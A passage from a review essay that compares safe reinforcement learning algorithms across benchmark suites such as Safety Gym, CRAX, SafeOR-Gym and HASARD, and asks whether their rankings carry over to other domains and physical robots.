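| Point Goal | 1.6; 0.68 | −1.3; 0.86 | TRPO-Lagrangian: 0.09; 0.79 |
| Car Goal | 1.4; 0.66 | −0.73; 0.82 | P3O: 0.36; 0.52 |
| Hopper Velocity | 860; 1.0 | 880; 1.0 | CUP: 1,000; 0.72 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48; 0.98 | −3.8; 0.99 | P3O: 94; 0.88 |

SB-TRPO improves on CPO most clearly on Car Circle, where the two are equally safe but SB-TRPO earns almost eight times as much reward. In videos of that task, CPO's car moves back and forth near the centre instead of circling. SB-TRPO convincingly beats the other methods on the two goal tasks, but its leads on the two push tasks are too small to confirm with five seeds. On Hopper Velocity, FOCOPS had a safe reward of 970 and was as safe as SB-TRPO, to the precision reported.

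Wagner and colleagues also tested their explanation of why SB-TRPO works by measuring the angle between each update and the direction that would most increase reward. An update at an angle above 90 degrees is expected to lower reward. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO's angles were mostly between 60 and 70 degrees, while CPO's were mostly around 90 or higher. This fits their explanation that CPO spends much of its training reducing cost alone.

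Some of SB-TRPO's gain over CPO could still come from other settings. Both algorithms approximate the inverse of a large matrix iteratively, but SB-TRPO used 50 iterations and CPO used SafePO's default of 15, so SB-TRPO's steps may have been more accurate. The main version of SB-TRPO also estimates the value of actions from recorded episodes, whereas CPO uses a second network. Running the SB-TRPO authors' code with β set to 1, above the values they tried, would come close to testing CPO under equal conditions.

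SB-TRPO is promising, but it addresses a narrower problem than most of these comparisons do. It has no setting for a positive cost limit, and its design assumes that accidents during training do no harm. Neither CRAX's comparison nor the one by Liu and colleagues includes it.

### SGPC and tight limits

Liu and colleagues published SGPC in 2026, so other teams have had little time to test it. It is designed to reduce the same swings in cost as PID control. An ordinary multiplier falls once the policy is safe, so the policy can go back over the limit in pursuit of reward. SGPC adds a second multiplier for its guidance towards safer actions. This multiplier grows whenever the search finds a safer action nearby and never falls, so the guidance resumes at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again.

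One comparison covered versions of SGPC built on SAC and TD3, Lagrangian and PID versions of the same two algorithms, and CVPO, a 2022 method that solves a convex optimisation problem at each policy update. Training lasted one million steps on four velocity tasks and three million on the humanoid task and the three navigation tasks. With a limit of 25, both SGPC versions met the limit on all eight tasks. The four Lagrangian and PID methods each met it on four to six tasks. CVPO met it on seven and missed it by 0.1 on the eighth.

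SGPC does less well under the usual ranking rule than this record suggests. One of the two SGPC versions had the highest safe return on Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid. Older methods won on Hopper and all three navigation tasks: CVPO on Hopper and PointGoal1, SAC with PID on CarGoal1, and TD3 with PID on PointButton1. On navigation, SGPC mainly lowered costs that were often already within or close to the limit.

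Its advantage is more useful when the limit is tight. Liu and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with limits of 15 and 5. The table shows how many results met each limit.

| Cost limit | Lagrangian and PID methods | CVPO | SGPC versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 of 16 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| 15 | 7 of 16 | 2 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| 5 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 8 of 8 |

SGPC is easier to trust than many new methods because it shares its base algorithm and most settings with the Lagrangian methods it is meant to improve. The paper also reports results with parts of SGPC removed. Without the term that pulls the policy towards the safer action, the SAC version's return on the Ant task fell from 2,886 to 1,580, and its cost rose from 7.0 to 15.5.

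The short training is a reason for caution, because Lagrangian methods probably meet the limit only once training has settled, which may take more than one million steps. In CRAX, SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on all four tasks after 500 million steps. The tasks and code differ, but SGPC's advantage might be that it becomes safe sooner, which would still be useful on a physical robot. In that case, longer training would shrink the gap. Training both methods for ten times as long on the same eight tasks would show whether it does.

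### Gains that held up

The oldest and most secure result is that training with a constraint makes policies much safer than training on reward alone. This holds in all three suites. In CRAX, PPO met the limit in 12% of combinations and PPO-Lagrangian in 96%. PPO-Lagrangian also met the limit most often of the eight constrained algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, in a different library and with much shorter training. For someone who needs to meet a positive limit, PPO-Lagrangian has better support than any newer method here.

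Other teams have also found smaller swings with PID control in several tests. At positive cost limits, later comparisons have not reproduced CPO's original advantage. P3O may improve return on harder tasks, but the evidence comes from CRAX, and P3O performed poorly in OmniSafe.

None of the newer methods that Tomilin and colleagues measured throughout training clearly meets the 2019 standard of both higher return and fewer accidents. Compared with PPO-Lagrangian, P3O exceeded the limit by more on most tasks, PPO-PID learned slightly more slowly, and FOCOPS barely learned some tasks at all. SafeDreamer, SB-TRPO and SGPC might do better, but finding out would start with running all three in the same suite as PPO-Lagrangian and measuring safety cost during training as well as for the final policy.

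## Whether a ranking holds outside the suite

A Safety Gym ranking helps an engineer choose a safe controller for a delivery van or a power grid only if the algorithms keep roughly the same order on problems their developers never tuned them for.

### Fitting methods to a suite

Researchers can still fit their algorithms to Safety Gym, despite the random layouts that Ray and colleagues built into it. A team typically tries many versions of an idea and publishes the one that scores best, and other teams build on the published methods that did well. After several rounds, the surviving algorithms suit whatever the tasks have in common. In Safety Gym, that includes three robots, a separate sensor for each kind of danger, a cost of 0 or 1 per step, and episodes of 1,000 steps. Most teams also set the cost limit at 25.

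Any of these can shape a design without anyone intending it. One example is the step size α for the multiplier in a Lagrangian method. An episode's cost in Safety Gym can't exceed 1,000, so with a limit of 25, one update raises the multiplier by at most 975α, and a team can find a value of α that works across the suite. On a power grid problem described below, one algorithm finished with a cost of 120,440. With the same α, a single update could raise the multiplier by more than 120,000α, and the penalty might outweigh the reward.

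Every Safety Gym episode puts hazards in unfamiliar positions, which tests whether a policy stays safe in new layouts. It doesn't test whether the algorithm that trained the policy generalises to new kinds of task, where the robot, the sensors and the dangers are all different. Rankings compare algorithms by the policies they train, so only results from other kinds of task can show how far a ranking extends.

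### The same code on driving and control tasks

The cleanest way to test a ranking is to keep the code fixed and change the task. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did this with SafeRL-Kit, a toolkit in which every algorithm builds on TD3. The study used six tasks and five seeds, and the goal was zero unsafe steps. One task came from Safety Gym. The others were an ant with a speed limit, a cart balancing a pole, a quadrotor following a circle, an arm pushing a cube past an obstacle, and a car in traffic.

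Four of the algorithms were older methods: the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues; a Lagrangian version of TD3; Recovery RL, which hands control to a backup policy when predicted risk is high; and Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), which learns a separate multiplier for each state. The table shows the percentage of unsafe steps after training.

| Task | FAC | Lagrangian | Recovery RL | Safety layer | TD3, ignoring cost |
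|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym, Point Goal | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Ant with speed limit | 1.1 | 27.2 | 15.1 | 12.7 | 95.3 |
| Pole balancing | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| Quadrotor path | 6.3 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 18.8 | 48.4 |
| Arm pushing a cube | 3.5 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| Driving | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The safety ranking of the four algorithms on Safety Gym holds exactly for pole balancing and almost exactly for driving, but on the ant task the Lagrangian method drops from second to last. Comparing the algorithms two at a time gives six pairs per task, or 30 over the five other tasks. The Safety Gym ranking correctly predicts the safer algorithm in 21 pairs, and one pair is tied. Guessing would get about 15 right, so the suite has some predictive value, but not much. Many of the differences are also too small to trust. On the quadrotor task, for instance,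 three algorithms are within 0.6 points of each other, and their 95% intervals extend 2 to 4 points either way.

These percentages don't measure how well each policy did its task. FAC was the safest of the four on Safety Gym, but it earned the lowest return, 9.7 compared with 12.2 to 13.6 for the others. It also had the lowest success rate in driving.

Changing only the robot may be enough to reorder the algorithms. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study with the toolkit, set the same speed limit of 1.5 metres per second for a four-wheeled race car. With the car, the Lagrangian method was the safest of the four older algorithms, with about 7 unsafe steps in an episode of up to 500, compared with 76 for the safety layer and 187 for Recovery RL. With the ant, the Lagrangian method was the least safe. Other settings may have changed between the two studies, and the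 ant result is noisy, with an interval of 14 points either way.

Each study also introduced its own method. The later study's method, Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), penalises predicted cost above a threshold and then adjusts each proposed action up to 20 times to make it safer. On the five tasks outside Safety Gym, USL had the fewest unsafe steps on four and came second to FAC in driving. The authors used the same penalty and threshold throughout rather than tuning them to each task, which is reassuring. But they also chose the tasks, so a test by another team would be more convincing.

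These results can't be combined with the rankings from Safety-Gymnasium or CRAX. SafeRL-Kit's Lagrangian method uses the same idea as PPO-Lagrangian but learns from stored experience. Neither study reports results for CPO, FOCOPS or P3O.

### Power grids, warehouses and factories

Operations research, the mathematical study of planning and scheduling, is much further from robot navigation. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) contains nine such problems, including when to switch generators on, when to service compressors and how much stock to reorder. The cost signal records broken rules, such as an overfilled store or a missed service. Many of the problems combine yes-or-no decisions with choices about quantities, so a small change to an action can make a plan impossible.

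The table shows how eight algorithms from OmniSafe performed with a cost limit of 25. It covers the nine problems and two variants, one with random machine failures and one with a larger power network.

| Algorithm | Met the limit, out of 11 | Wins (highest safe return) |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 7 | 3 |
| CPO | 6 | 0 |
| CRPO | 5 | 3 |
| FOCOPS | 5 | 0 |
| P3O | 4 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2 | 1 |
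| SAC with PID | 1 | 0 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 1 | 0 |

TRPO-Lagrangian has the best overall record. The three algorithms at the bottom all learn from stored experience, and some of their failures were extreme. On the compressor problem, both SAC versions had a cost of 11,461. They also had by far the highest return, apparently because they saved money by leaving demand unmet. SAC-Lagrangian had met the limit on all four CRAX tasks where Tomilin and colleagues tried it, but that reliability didn't carry over.

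On four problems, no algorithm met the limit. These were blending raw materials, two versions of factory scheduling, and planning production at a plant that separates air into liquid gases. The lowest constraint cost at the air plant was 11,748, about 470 times the limit. Ramanujam and colleagues say the scheduling and blending problems are hard because the set of allowed actions changes abruptly, which makes gradual improvement unreliable. Such changes are rare in robot navigation, so years of progress on Safety Gym would not necessarily have made algorithms better at handling them.

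CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian can be compared across the most suites. TRPO-Lagrangian ranked higher on Safety Gym, and on Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks it met the limit as often as CPO and had smaller violations. On the seven SafeOR-Gym problems where at least one of them was safe, TRPO-Lagrangian ranked higher on four and CPO on three, so TRPO-Lagrangian led again, but by too little to mean much.

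The results for P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO changed far more. In CRAX, P3O had eight wins, FOCOPS had six and CRPO had three, while in SafeOR-Gym CRPO had three and the others had none. P3O and CRPO both met the limit on the same four SafeOR-Gym problems, and CRPO earned more on all four. On the basic generator problem, P3O's schedule cost 556,000 to operate and CRPO's cost 237,000. OmniSafe's version of P3O also did badly on Safety-Gymnasium, so the code, rather than the change of domain, could explain its poor results here. SafeOR-Gym's comparison leaves out PPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm with the strongest record of meeting positive limits on robot tasks.

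Ramanujam and colleagues use a different scoring rule. They rescale return and cost to run from 0 to 1 on each problem, then calculate

score = α × return − (1 − α) × cost

for 101 values of α between 0 and 1. The best algorithm is the one that leads for the most values. TRPO-Lagrangian comes first by this rule too, as the best on three of the eight problems in the main results. But the two SAC versions tie for best on the compressor problem, despite exceeding the limit by a factor of more than 450. Rescaling turns even an enormous cost into a number no greater than 1, and a high return can outweigh it. The authors acknowledge that their rule can favour high-reward methods in this way.

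An advantage of SafeOR-Gym over the robot suites is that, for some problems, standard optimisation software can find the best plan that breaks no rules. On the basic generator problem, TRPO-Lagrangian's operating cost was 11% above the optimum. On the inventory problem, the optimal plan earned 11,266 and the best learned policy, from CRPO, earned 7,599. A traditional rule, which orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a set level, earned 10,949. A company that compared only the learning algorithms would have missed this much simpler method, which earned 44% more than CRPO.

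The published standard deviations come from ten test episodes of each trained policy rather than from repeated training runs, so close rankings here deserve as much caution as those on robot tasks.

### Learning from images

HASARD is a suite built on the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only a first-person image of 160 × 120 pixels. Its six tasks include carrying weapons without getting overloaded, collecting medicine but not poison, and climbing down a cave without falling far. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) trained PPO, PPO with a fixed penalty, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, Sauté and P3O for 500 million steps with five seeds. CRAX includes the same six methods, and Tomilin is the first author of both papers, so the comparison is unusually close, although the code is different.

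The algorithms behaved similarly in some ways across the two suites. P3O earned high rewards in both but exceeded the cost limit on several tasks, and Sauté often exceeded it too. PPO-Lagrangian again kept its cost close to the limit.

PPO-PID and PPO-Lagrangian ranked differently in CRAX and HASARD. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit more often, and the two earned similar returns. In HASARD, PPO-PID met the limit consistently and most often had the best result, while PPO-Lagrangian often earned the least reward. On the easiest version of the weapons task, PPO-PID earned 8.99 at a cost of 49.8, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 7.51 at a cost of 52.4. All of PPO-PID's failures in CRAX were narrow, so the difference in how often it was safe may mean little, but the reward gap in HASARD is harder to dismiss.

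Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-PID on three increasingly hard levels, dividing the training equally among them. Compared with training only on the hardest level, this raised the reward from 6.7 to 18.8 on the medicine task and from 11.5 to 15.3 on a task with moving targets. Gradual training had also helped on several CRAX tasks, so it may be worth trying on a new problem before switching algorithms.

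Much of the difficulty in HASARD comes from visual perception rather than from staying safe. Giving each type of object its own flat colour raised PPO-PID's reward on one task by 21%, with a similar safety cost. Adding the distance to each point in the image raised PPO's reward on another task by 34%. An algorithm with better vision could therefore rank higher without handling the safety limit any better.

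*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) raised a similar concern about AI safety benchmarks more broadly, finding that scores on many of them largely track a model's general capability. The papers that introduced CRAX, HASARD and SafeOR-Gym don't include an equivalent test for safe reinforcement learning. Such a test could check whether an algorithm's return without any constraint predicts its rank with one. Less capable algorithms might score better on cost, because a robot that can barely move has few accidents.

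### Tests on physical robots

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) compares reinforcement learning with control engineering, which usually starts from equations for how a machine moves. The paper's own tests were all in simulation, on a cart that balances a pole and a simplified quadrotor. One controller, GP-MPC, started with a physical model whose parameters were badly overestimated, then used data to correct it. It reached its best performance with at most about a tenth of the data that PPO and SAC needed. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to starting with a model, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't do.

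They also changed the conditions after training. RAP trains a policy against an adversary that disturbs its commands. The policy coped well with random noise in those commands but was less robust to a change in the length of the pole, so its training had not prepared it for disturbances in general.

A competition at the 2022 IROS robotics conference took safe-control-gym to real hardware. As Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition*, describe it, teams wrote programs to fly a small quadrotor through a series of gates to a target. There were four simulated levels:

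- Level 0 gave the program perfect knowledge of the drone and the course.
- Level 1 varied the drone's mass and inertia.
- Level 2 also varied the positions of gates and obstacles.
- Level 3 changed all of these between episodes.

The last stage used a real drone. A flight succeeded only if it had no collisions and broke no other constraints. The organisers then ranked successful entries by speed and by how much data and computation they used.

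The simulation was accurate enough for this task. The organisers flew seven test controllers 30 times each, on paths from under 2 metres to over 10 metres long. On average, the real path was less than 5 centimetres from the simulated one. The simulator ran the drone's own control software, and the contestants' programs only sent that software targets such as positions and speeds. A neural network that directly controlled the motors might not have transferred as well.

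The competition provides little evidence about how constrained algorithms rank. One of the top three teams, from the University of Science and Technology of China, used geometry to plan a path around obstacles and standard optimisation to smooth it. The learned part was a small network, trained on records of 16 flights, that estimated the error in the drone's assumed mass.

The gap between simulation and reality was much larger in a 2023 air hockey competition, which Liu, Günster and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*. Teams developed players for a large industrial arm in an ideal simulator. The organisers judged the players in a modified simulator that added disturbances and missing observations, and teams could use it only once a day. Players received penalty points for leaving the table area, exceeding the arm's limits or computing too slowly.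 Safety took priority over performance, as in Safety Gym. The organisers sorted the teams into three safety levels and compared performance only within each level.

The winner of the qualifying round had trained a policy to imitate movements calculated with optimal control, and an entry based on PPO came second. The top three teams from the later tournament played on real arms. All three did considerably worse than in simulation, even though the organisers had added another safety layer and helped tune each system by hand. Because of this help, the official results used only the simulated games.

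Liu, Günster and colleagues also found that players trained with penalties for unsafe behaviour could meet the safety requirements in familiar situations but fail catastrophically in unfamiliar ones. Teams that relied more on engineered components, such as explicit calculations of the arm's movement, complied better. Other methods that learn safety only from a cost signal may have the same problem, although the competition didn't compare constrained algorithms such as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

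The drone setup could provide that test. A team could train CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O in simulation with five seeds each, then fly each of the 20 policies 30 times. The 600 flights, about three times as many as the organisers made to check their simulator, would show whether the ranking from simulation holds on at least one real machine.

### Who writes the cost function

Even a perfect simulator would leave out part of the problem, because outside a benchmark someone has to decide what counts as harm, write it down and find a way to detect it. In Safety Gym, the cost signal is correct by definition. The algorithm learns from it at every step whether it did something unsafe, and the same signal determines its score. An algorithm that keeps within the limit of a badly written cost function would still rank first, and could still be dangerous. Critics therefore say that constraints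 only move the specification problem to the cost function.

SafeOR-Gym shows how easily such errors can arise. According to the description of its compressor problem, product bought from outside counts towards meeting demand, but the printed cost formula omits these purchases. The mistake may be only in the paper, but a program that followed the formula would penalise a plant for a shortage even if it had bought what it needed.

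The suite also shows that the line between reward and cost can be a matter of judgement. Failing to supply enough electricity lowers the reward when the task is to schedule generators, but adds to the cost when the task is to decide where to build them. Ramanujam and colleagues generally reserve costs for violations that are critical to safety or physically impossible. That principle is reasonable, but two careful designers could apply it differently and get different rankings.

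Ray and colleagues reply that designers don't have to write cost functions by hand. Researchers already train reward functions from human data, for example by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer, and could train cost functions the same way. Besides conjecturing that prohibitions transfer between tasks, Ray and colleagues expect separate prohibitions to be easier to learn, because algorithms usually need less data when they can use a problem's structure.

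There is some evidence that agents can learn prohibitions from people. For example, Saunders and colleagues trained a program to imitate a human overseer. But the program learned about particular Atari games, so their result doesn't show that a learned prohibition transfers.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, proposed a method that addresses transfer more directly. The agent first explores and trains a "safety critic", a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure. The agent then learns a new task while the critic steers it away from risky actions. The critic can learn about danger only if the first phase includes unsafe actions, so that phase has to take place where failures do little harm.

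This method transfers knowledge of how to avoid failure, but it takes the definition of failure as given, and the objection is about that definition. A critic might predict collisions perfectly on a new task and still miss a kind of harm that nobody had labelled. A cost function learned from people could cover more kinds of harm, but like the air hockey players, it might be wrong in situations unlike its training data. If the learned cost were too low in those situations, training for reward could push the policy towards them.

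Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX, HASARD, SafeOR-Gym and SafeRL-Kit all give the algorithm the same cost signal that they use to score it, so their rankings can't settle the argument. A modified Safety Gym could test part of it. People would label short clips from the Goal task as safe or unsafe, and researchers would train a cost function on the labels. An algorithm would then learn the Push task using that function, without access to the true cost until the final scoring. Comparing this policy with one trained on the true cost would show how much less safe it is. Goal and Push share the same robots and many of the same dangers, so this would be an easy case for transfer, and a large loss of safety would be strong evidence against the conjecture.
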